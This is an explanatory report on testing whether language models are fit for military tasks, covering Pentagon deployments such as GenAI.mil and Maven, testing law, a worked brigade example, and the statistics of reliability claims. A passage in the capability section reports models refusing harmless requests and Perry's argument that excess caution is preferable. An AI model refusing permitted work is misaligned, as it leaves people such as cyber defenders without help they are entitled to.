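# Assessing whether a language model is fit for a military task when models change every few months

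## How militaries use language models and how they tested equipment before

The United States armed forces now offer commercial language models, the software behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to about three million people, and have used such models in fighting a war. The companies that make the models replace them every few months. Militaries developed their testing methods for equipment that changes slowly. Testers take a vehicle to a range, record how it performs with a real crew, and apply the result to every vehicle of the same design. To assess whether a language model is fit for a military task, testers need similarly strong evidence, but the company may replace the model before they finish their report.

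### Models and systems

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which produces a large file of numbers that stays fixed until the developer makes a new version. For each next fragment, the program calculates a probability for every candidate and, in most products, draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can bring different answers on different runs. For example, in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot, an assistant then running on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which military documents it could usefully summarise. They repeated the conversation on another day and got a longer list, for no reason they could see. Copilot is also an online service that Microsoft can alter at any time, so a user who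 sees a changed answer cannot easily tell whether chance or a new version produced it.

The same two researchers asked Copilot to summarise a handbook and a mission report, and it did both well. It would also have translated them, turned them into a quiz or drafted a reply. One model can do all these tasks, though nobody built it specifically for any of them.

Soldiers and officials almost always use a language model as part of a larger system, which includes its instructions, data sources, tools, settings and interface. Changing any of these can change the answers even when the model stays the same. For example, two headquarters can run the same release of Gemini and get quite different results because only one has connected it to a library of current intelligence reports.

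### From travel forms to target lists

Militaries use language models most widely for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial models for service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. According to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, officials have also boasted of using the portal to generate reports to Congress.

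GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In late September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, also put the total at 1.7 million and said that about half a million of them used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure above Mazol's total, so one of the numbers is probably out of date or counts something else. All these figures measure popularity rather than the quality of the work, which Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, found was still an open question in June. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, used the phrase "fit for purpose" at the September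 conference to mean choosing models of the right size to save computing power.

Intelligence and planning staffs use language models mostly through the Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and reports on a single map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and NATO allies among its users. One component, a language model, lets analysts question uploaded documents in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections from separate computer-vision models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, in *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, that Maven can sift through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. The spokesperson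 said use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day during the war with Iran. The Pentagon declined to give examples of the results.

That war, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 and is the best-documented case of the third use, ranking targets by priority. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), Stanley said in a sworn statement for a court case that Maven had enabled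 US forces to hit 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours, and that Grok was by then in use within Maven.

Accounts differ on how much of that a language model did. During the opening strikes, the model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since moved to replace. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude recommended no targets itself and served as a sophisticated interface that helped an operator coordinate the other modules, several of which are older than any language model. The two accounts would require different tests. If Claude ranked targets, testers would need to compare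 its rankings with those of experienced targeting officers. If it only relayed what other modules had found, they would need to check that it relayed the findings accurately and completely.

Neither account puts the model in sole charge. In the sequence Defense One describes, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist then matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander. Planners and operations staff then turn the result into orders. Maven compresses some of these steps, but policy still requires people to select every target.

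On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to a military base, and according to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that American intelligence maps had never been updated to show the conversion. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, while Defense One blames a targeting process that ran faster than people could check the data. It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the error, but stale data can cause a fatal mistake even when a system's model works exactly as it did in the laboratory.

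The public evidence on how well Maven performs is mostly about speed. CSIS quotes an assessment that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than two thousand. This comparison measures output per person, not how many targets were wrong. The result also predates the language model, since Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

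### How the Pentagon tested equipment before

A new American weapon traditionally goes through developmental testing, operational testing, security authorization and then fielding, though the stages overlap. In developmental testing, engineers test the weapon in laboratories and on ranges to see whether it meets its specification, and they fix what fails. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adapts this stage to equipment that contains AI.

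The operational test puts the item in the hands of ordinary troops under realistic conditions. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed an initial operational test. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan in writing before the test begins. The contractor's employees may not take part in conducting the test unless the military plans to have them operate or maintain the system in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as an operational test. Afterwards, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the "items or components actually tested are effective and suitable for combat". If the Pentagon decides to put a weapon into use early,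 the director must report as soon as practicable after that decision.

Security authorization assesses only whether a product and the network that hosts it can hold sensitive data safely. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) also makes cybersecurity part of the operational test, with representative users and a representative environment. For cloud software, the Pentagon grades hosting environments by "Impact Level". The models on GenAI.mil have cleared Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data. This stage can be slow. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that the company's product was coming to the portal, and it went live at the end of August "after months of security testing" (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Level 5 clearance is evidence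 that a travel form will not leak, but not that the model filled it in correctly or can summarise an intelligence report.

Fielding comes last. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes how the responsible operational authority declares initial operational capability once a unit has its equipment and training and can carry out its mission.

All of this assumes that the tested item and the fielded item are the same. The statute's phrase about items "actually tested" makes sense because a factory then makes copies of them, and a radar that passed in spring is still the same radar in autumn. Older military AI fits the assumption fairly well. Suppose a classifier labels satellite images as showing a missile launcher or not, so that each label is either right or wrong. Testers hold back 2,000 images whose contents analysts have already established, run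 the classifier on them and count 60 mistakes, an error rate of 3 per cent. That remains a fair estimate as long as nobody retrains the classifier and the images keep coming from similar sensors over similar ground. New enemy camouflage can make it inaccurate, which is one reason why the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, calls for an independent set of test data that the developers never see and that includes unfamiliar examples.

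A general language model is much harder to test. When the Pentagon hired Scale AI in 2024 to work out how to test such models, DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing* explained that a model might give five answers to one question, all broadly accurate but worded differently enough to change their meaning. An answer key can't settle which is best. Scale AI planned to have Defense Department insiders write questions and reference answers, which would then go through several layers of review. Even a good set of questions covers only the tasks its writers thought of, and staff officers will soon find others. Vendors also keep releasing new versions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast narrow systems, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many and keep changing. In their view, this makes "test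 now, deploy forever" obsolete.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual requires testers to keep pace with the AI model's development, continue testing after fielding, and evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including the people in it. But as issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, the category that includes language models. Its drafters promised to extend it once test procedures for such systems had matured.

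### Who does what

The vendor, such as Google or OpenAI, trains the model and decides when to release the next one. Soldiers often get the model through a second company. Palantir, for example, supplies the layer that connects a language model to Maven, and advertises that the layer can work with many models. But switching models on a classified network is harder than that suggests. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, as saying that he could not "just turn on a few other models".

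The Pentagon's central AI office is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads. It was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name marks no technical advance, and the 2024 manual still uses the old one. The office leads the department's AI deployments and has had sole charge of Maven since the spring. Under the manual, it also issues guidance and methods for testing AI, so the same office both fields these systems and advises on how to test them. It has released less information publicly since the name change. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme.

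The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is independent of the programmes, approves test plans and reports to Congress, while the services' own test agencies plan and run the trials. Michael's office, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is responsible for developmental testing. It and the director publish a joint list of the programmes that both will follow closely. The legal duty to hold an operational test before full production applies to major weapon programmes, which do not include a chatbot for unclassified paperwork.

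The unit commander decides how far to rely on the system and answers for what the unit does with it. Commanders seldom see a test first-hand and have to work from other people's results. By the time they get those results, the vendor may have released a new model, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for new frontier models to be in use within 30 days of release. It is then unclear how much the results show about the new model, which may or may not be nearly identical to the one tested.

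## What it means for a model to be fit for a task

Whether a system is fit depends on its version, the task, the conditions, the users, and the standard it must meet, which in turn depends on the consequences of errors. A change in any of these can change the answer, so a test result helps a commander judge a new model only if the testers recorded exactly what they tested.

The intelligence staff of a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, might use a language model to pull unit names and locations out of field reports for the commander's daily summary. The system passes its test in March, but in April the vendor releases a new version that changes an unfamiliar unit's name to a better-known one, an error the March version never made. Even if the vendor changes nothing, the March test may no longer apply. The staff may start asking the system what each enemy unit intends to do,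 which nobody tested. The brigade may move to a sector where a partner army writes the reports and spells place names differently. The two analysts who checked every entry may leave, and their replacements may paste the list into the summary without reading it. Artillery planners may also begin to use the list, so that a wrong digit, which used to lead to an embarrassing correction, could kill someone.

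### The four terms in Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to choose technologies "optimized for their intended use" and to assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Each of these four adjectives has its own definition, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

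Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including some that nobody intended. Suppose the brigade requires 98 correct entries out of 100. A system that gets 99 right on typed reports, the input it was meant for, but only 70 on garbled radio transcripts is reliable but not robust. A system that gets 85 right on both is robust, because its performance holds steady, but not reliable, because it falls short of the required 98.

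Some published measures capture whether a model's answers are consistent but not whether they are correct. *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), an Air Force officer's paper on when commanders should trust language models, cites a benchmark that compared models' answers before and after testers altered the input. The weakest models' answers stayed 88 per cent similar in meaning, and the strongest models' answers nearly 98 per cent. A model that gave the same wrong answer both times would score well on this measure.

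Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does and what results, and to "take corrective action as needed". If the brigade's staff can get the model to list only enemy units by rewriting its instructions, the system is steerable. But if it runs overnight, keeps no record of which report each entry came from and sends the list straight to other headquarters, nobody can catch or recall a mistake, so it is not controllable. A system can also be controllable but not steerable, as when analysts can trace and delete every entry but the model keeps adding guesses about enemy intentions however they word the instructions.

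*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays on the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets steerable as "steerable to the commander's intent". The official definition is looser, since it would also cover a model that only the vendor can steer. Nguyen adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". None of the four definitions contains a number, and somebody has to specify what "as required" and "given conditions" mean for each use case. The memorandum separately orders agencies to draw up standard test methods.

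### Capability, willingness, law and trust

A model's general capability is a good reason to try it on a task, but it doesn't show that the model is fit for it. Perry describes a model from the French company Mistral that came second on knowledge learned in training and did badly on almost everything else. A small model with modest scores may still be good at copying unit names out of reports.

A model may have the knowledge a task requires and still refuse to answer. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Perry notes that Meta's Llama 2 refused many that were harmless. One published list of questions that models should decline includes questions about malware and explosives, which cyber defenders and bomb-disposal teams need to ask. A model that refuses these questions is unfit for that work. Removing the refusals produces an answer, but it may be wrong. Perry would rather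 have a model that is too cautious than one that is too permissive, because a person can override a refusal but may be unable to undo a reckless action.

A lawful use can also go badly, since a poor summary doesn't in itself violate the law of war. A system that is very good at finding enemy vehicles may still recommend strikes that the law forbids. Lawyers need evidence about how a system behaves, and Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that testing can supply it. American policy already requires a legal review of new systems. Callahan proposes asking whether the military can prove that "this specific AI system, in this specific context" does its task consistently with legal obligations, instead of asking whether AI can be trustworthy.

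Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilian ones. To test it, Callahan would have testers run the system on thousands of ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a simple accuracy score cannot measure whether a system respects it. Callahan would give the system simulated problems, such as a command post near a school, and check whether it suggests a smaller munition, a different angle of attack or a non-kinetic method (one that uses no physical force). Testers would also check whether it advises against striking when the harm would be excessive. He wants the tests to match the mission, so a system for targeting at sea would face different scenarios from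 one for planning in a dense city.

Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. The argument is still sound, though it works better for distinction than for proportionality. Whether a truck in a test carried fighters is a matter of fact, but experienced lawyers can disagree about whether a given harm is excessive, so a proportionality test partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the answers. Perry adds that some rules of war refer to human acts of mind, such as "recognizing" and "doubting", which are hard to translate into software. A legal review can therefore use test results as evidence, but a lawyer still has to judge what they mean, and the commander remains responsible for the attack.

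Trust is a user's attitude, and it can be high even when the system is bad. Perry cites a study in which people rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than that of *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. Those ratings measure readers' opinions of the advice rather than its quality. Perry adds that trust depends on the setting. He trusts his dog not to take food off the table, but only while Perry is in the room.

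### Perry's "Trust Triad"

Perry proposes assessing a model as a commander would assess a lieutenant, on character, competence and control. Character covers machine ethics, fairness and safety. Competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy, and control covers transparency and accountability. He breaks these down into measures and gives each a weight between 0.8 and 1.5. Knowledge learned in training and factual accuracy when the prompt contains false information both get 1.5. Resistance to hallucination, meaning plausible invention, gets 1.4. Privacy gets only 0.8 because, Perry argues, secure networks and classification rules already protect military data.

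He then ranks 13 models using results from TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, and finds that OpenAI's and Meta's are the strongest on the measures he considers most important. He compares the rankings by judgment rather than multiplying scores by the weights, because the measures use scales too different to combine. He cannot assess control because its two measures, each with a weight of 1.3, are proposed tests that do not yet exist. In the meantime, he suggests that commanders ask whether they can understand why a system made a recommendation and trace it to particular inputs.

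The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to approve a system. A ranking shows which model did best, but the best of 13 may still not be good enough to use. The weights apply to military decision support as a whole, although privacy should count for much more in a system that handles medical files than in one that summarises published doctrine. Weighted totals also let small strengths make up for a serious weakness. If Perry had added up weighted scores on a common scale, one point gained on each of two privacy measures (0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6) would have outweighed one point lost on accuracy under false prompts (1.5).

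The paper also shows how quickly such a ranking becomes outdated. The models it covers include GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were already old when Air University Press accepted the paper in May 2025. The press published it in March 2026.

### Compared with what?

A pass mark needs a baseline. No system or staff section meets the simplest one, perfection, so a commander who insists on it keeps the present process and its mistakes. Perry observes that many commanders prefer an 80 per cent solution now to a perfect one that comes too late.

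The current human process is a fairer comparison, provided that somebody measures it. Staffs seldom know how many units their own analysts miss at the end of a night shift. Perry argues against requiring models to explain their outputs during a battle, because officers often act on intuition and construct the reasons afterwards. He would ask instead whether a system behaves consistently, ethically and within acceptable margins of error. That is reasonable for routine work, but equal error rates can hide a difference in risk. Ten brigades using the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas tired analysts in ten brigades will probably make different ones.

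The best available alternative is often the hardest baseline to beat. For the brigade, it might be a simple program that searches for names on a known list, or a new report form with separate boxes for unit and location. A language model that does better than tired analysts but worse than the form is not worth installing. When a vendor offers a new version, the best alternative is usually the old version, so the new one has to beat that too.

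### A specification for the brigade's summary

Before testing starts, the brigade should write down what would count as success. Here is one way to do it, with invented numbers.

The system consists of one named release of a model, its exact instructions and settings, the brigade's list of unit names, and a screen that shows each entry in the model's output beside the report sentence it came from. The task is to list every friendly or enemy unit in the day's reports, with its latest reported location and the time of the report. This output goes only into the daily summary.

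The system receives between 60 and 150 reports a day in English, some typed and some transcribed from radio, with the usual abbreviations and typing errors. Handwritten reports, photographs and reports in other languages are excluded. Reports stop at 18:00 and the draft has to be ready by 18:10. Two trained intelligence analysts then have 30 minutes to check it.

Testers count the errors that remain after the analysts' check, since those reach the commander. Each error has a penalty in points and a limit.

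| Error | Example | Cost | Most allowed per 1,000 units named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled but recognisable name | "Batallion" | 1 | 20 |
| Duplicate | One company appears under its number and its nickname | 5 | 5 |
| Missed unit | A report names a company and the list omits it | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong or outdated location | Two digits swapped, or last week's position | 20 | 3 |
| Invented entry | A unit that no report mentions | 50 | 1 |
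| Friend and enemy confused | A friendly patrol listed as hostile | 100 | 0 |

A swapped digit in a map reference does far more harm than a misspelling. The first three figures of a six-figure grid reference give the distance east in hundreds of metres, so writing 843 for 483 moves a unit 36 kilometres. Missing a unit is also a serious error, because an analyst who checks the draft entry by entry will find nothing to suggest that the unit was left out.

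To pass, the system must stay within every limit, its output must incur no more penalty points than a list the same analysts compile by hand, and the analysts must finish on time. Suppose the handmade list incurs 150 points per 1,000 units. Version A leaves 18 misspellings and two missed units, for 58 points, and passes if the analysts finish on time. Version B leaves ten misspellings, eight missed units and two cases of friend and enemy confused, for 370 points, and fails. Both versions make 20 errors, so a report of accuracy alone would give 98 per cent for both. Checking the limit of zero requires a large enough test, because a short one can easily miss a rare error.

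### Why the same model may fail at nominating targets

Suppose the brigade now asks version A's model to read the same reports and propose targets. The brigade can infer very little from the model's earlier pass about how well it will do this. An analyst can check a unit's name against one sentence in a few seconds, but a target nomination may draw on dozens of reports, and no single sentence shows whether it is right. The enemy also has a reason to deceive the system, for example by planting false reports or making a civilian lorry look military.

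The same error rate is much more harmful when targets are rare. Suppose the reports describe 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. A system recognises 48 of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers, so it also nominates about 100 ordinary vehicles. About two nominations in three are wrong, although the system classifies 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. People could still review every nomination, but they would need enough time and information to reject most of them.

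The task also requires judgments that extraction does not, such as whether a target is worth a strike and what the strike would do to people nearby. A system that passes the target test might still fail on the summary, because a system tuned to find launchers may leave out the supply companies that the commander wants listed.

### Are frontier models too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

The best-known public claim about a language model's fitness for a military task came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems, the most advanced ones, were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude in such weapons and for mass surveillance of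 Americans, and the Pentagon wanted both limits removed.

The statement defines fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack targets with no person involved at any point. Amodei accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. He used the judgment of trained professional troops as his baseline. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he also said that the field had not solved a "basic unpredictability" in AI models.

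Copilot's differing answers to the same question showed that this unpredictability is real, but variation alone doesn't prove that a system is unfit. A model may word its answer differently on each run and still choose the right target, or it may choose the same wrong target every time. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, Anthropic told a court that it "has never tested Claude for those uses" and lacked confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare. That supports a narrower claim than Amodei's, that nobody had publicly shown Claude to be fit. It is still a good reason not to field such a weapon, since whoever wants to field it should have to show that it works, but it doesn't establish how often the weapon would fail.

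In its replies, the Pentagon mostly addressed other questions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If so, the two sides had little to disagree about in practice, unless they meant different things by "autonomous". Nolan (2026) raised that possibility at the time in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who ran the negotiations, made the remarks quoted in that headline.

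Michael's more substantial reply was that risk varies with the task. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December he had asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. In March, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael gave a fuller version, in which an operator has 90 seconds to respond and might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. He said an automatic response would carry little risk "because it's in space". He also described a laser that defends a base full of sleeping soldiers against drones.

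These examples count against any blanket claim. In the missile case, the present human process may be no defence at all, so trained troops are the wrong baseline. Few civilians are in orbit, so few could be hit there. But Michael's "low risk" refers only to the danger of hitting the wrong thing. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he said that AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy. A system that picks the decoy lets the warhead through. The examples also show why autonomy might be useful, but not that any system can do the job. Michael was speaking of AI in general, not of a language model such as Claude.

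Michael says that Anthropic offered exceptions for both cases, and that he replied that he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. This is a strong objection to having to ask a vendor's permission for each use, but it does not apply to testing, because the Pentagon can test each use when it arises. Michael told Pirate Wires that military use was already subject to many restrictions and "safety qualification tests", but the Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI left out generative models when it was issued.

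The courts have not settled the reliability question. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026). Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record for its actions "slim". But the company's right to criticise the Pentagon does not depend on whether it is correct about what its model can do.

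Evidence for Amodei's claim would come from trials of a complete weapon, with its sensors and software, on a defined mission. Testers would run the same scenarios many times, include civilians and deliberate deception, and also test trained crews in them. If the weapon attacked protected people more often than the agreed standard allowed, or if trivial changes in the input greatly altered its choices, the claim would hold for that system and mission. If the weapon met the standard in scenarios its developers had never seen, including ones designed to fool it, the claim would be false for that system and mission, though it could still be true for a different mission. The war with Iran provides little evidence either way, because policy required people to select every target.

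A claim of this kind needs to specify a task because "autonomous weapon" covers both a laser that shoots down drones over a base and a drone that hunts people in a town. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, found in July that there was still no agreement on what the term means. The claim also needs a model version, because "frontier AI systems" refers to different models every few months, and a date, so that readers know which models were available and what had been tested by then. Amodei wrote "today", so his statement should not be applied to models released since. A testable version of his claim would be that a specific release of Claude, in a specific drone attacking armed vehicles in a town without human approval, hits civilian vehicles more often than a trained crew does.

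## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

Testers can calculate in advance how many trials a reliability claim needs. The number depends on the failure rate they want to rule out and how sure they want to be, so it does not shrink when a vendor releases a better model.

### What a clean run shows

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases and trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that fails on 1 per cent of cases has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so a perfect score on 100 trials is weak evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent.

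When a system passes all *n* trials, statisticians usually report a 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate, which is the rate *p* at which it would have only a one in 20 chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing 99 per cent reliability at this confidence level takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9 per cent takes 2,995, so each additional nine requires about ten times as many trials.

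If an expert needs ten minutes to score each output, those two tests take about 50 and 500 hours for every version. Five hundred hours is a month's work for three people, and the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release. The brigade's list of units is faster to test. If an analyst can check a name in half a minute, 2,995 names take 25 hours.

A good system can also fail such a test. One that errs once in 200 cases has half the error rate that a 99 per cent standard allows, yet it would complete 299 trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time. Testers can run more trials and accept a few failures. 473 trials with one failure support the same claim as 299 with none, and so do 628 with two. Testers have to fix the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good, they will pass bad systems more often than the 95 per cent confidence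 level implies.

Given these bounds, version A may not have deserved its pass in the invented brigade example. It missed two units in 1,000, which was under the limit of five, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per 1,000. To be confident that the true rate is within the limit, the brigade would need to test about 1,260 names and find no more than two misses. Similarly, if the system never confuses friend and enemy in a test of 1,000 names, its true rate of confusion could still be as high as three per 1,000. If the summary names 100 units a day, that could mean about two confusions a week.

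### Long tasks

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any error ruins the result, a 20-step task succeeds about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task 37 per cent. To succeed 99 per cent of the time over 20 steps, the system must get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time. Similarly, if the brigade's list has 100 names a day and each name is right 99.9 per cent of the time, about one summary in ten contains an error.

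*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a formula for how many steps a task can have before the chance of success falls to a chosen level *s*. If *p* is the model's accuracy per step, the number of steps is ln *s* / ln *p*. A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and for one with 99.9 per cent the figure is 693 steps. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore matter a great deal on a long task.

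The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects its own mistakes. Models sometimes correct themselves, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but accuracy can also fall as tasks get longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open models a task whose steps a program could check, in a short version and a version twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same opening steps when those steps were part of the longer version. Much of the loss came from the longer lists in the prompt. The brigade should test its system on a full load of 150 reports, because accuracy on ten may not carry over.

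*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested 10 models over 23,392 attempts and also found that average success fell with task length, from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 52.1 per cent on very long ones, and that some models declined faster than simple compounding predicts.

The best-known measure of AI progress reveals little about high reliability. METR, an independent evaluator, reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of task length. On that assumption, the horizon would be about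 a third as long for 80 per cent success and one sixty-ninth as long for 99 per cent, which reduces 27 hours to 23 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. The curves that Zhao quotes for recent models would put the 99 per cent horizon between one and 15 minutes, though he argues that such curves cannot show how risk changes within a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

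### Running the same item again

Two systems with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose one always fails on the same ten reports out of 100, and another has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any report each time it is run. Both are 90 per cent accurate on average. Once the staff know which kind of report the first system fails on, they can handle those reports by hand. They can't do this with the second system, but they can run it several times on each report and take the majority answer. Repeated runs would not help the first system because it would fail on the same reports every time.

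Running 30 reports ten times each measures a model's consistency well, but it is a poor substitute for 300 different reports when measuring reliability, because runs of the same report tend to succeed or fail together. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83 per cent of sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. In an older result on customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on a single attempt 61 per cent of the time and on all eight of eight attempts 25 per cent of the time. If the runs had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2 per cent of the time.

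A correlation, ranging from 0 to 1, measures how similar the results of repeated runs of the same item are. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) defines it as the variance of the success rate between items, divided by *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the average success rate. It is 0 when every item is equally hard and 1 when the model either always passes or always fails each item. If testers run each item *m* times, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × the correlation gives the equivalent number of independent trials. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results varied. The correlation is then two-thirds, and METR's usual six runs of a task are equivalent to about 1.4 independent trials.

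### Have agents become more reliable?

An agent is a system in which a model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents' reliability had kept pace with their accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. They ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked each agent how confident it was.

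The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same result and 0.36 if one differs. The first version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task without a unanimous result, so the consistency figures in the early coverage are too low.

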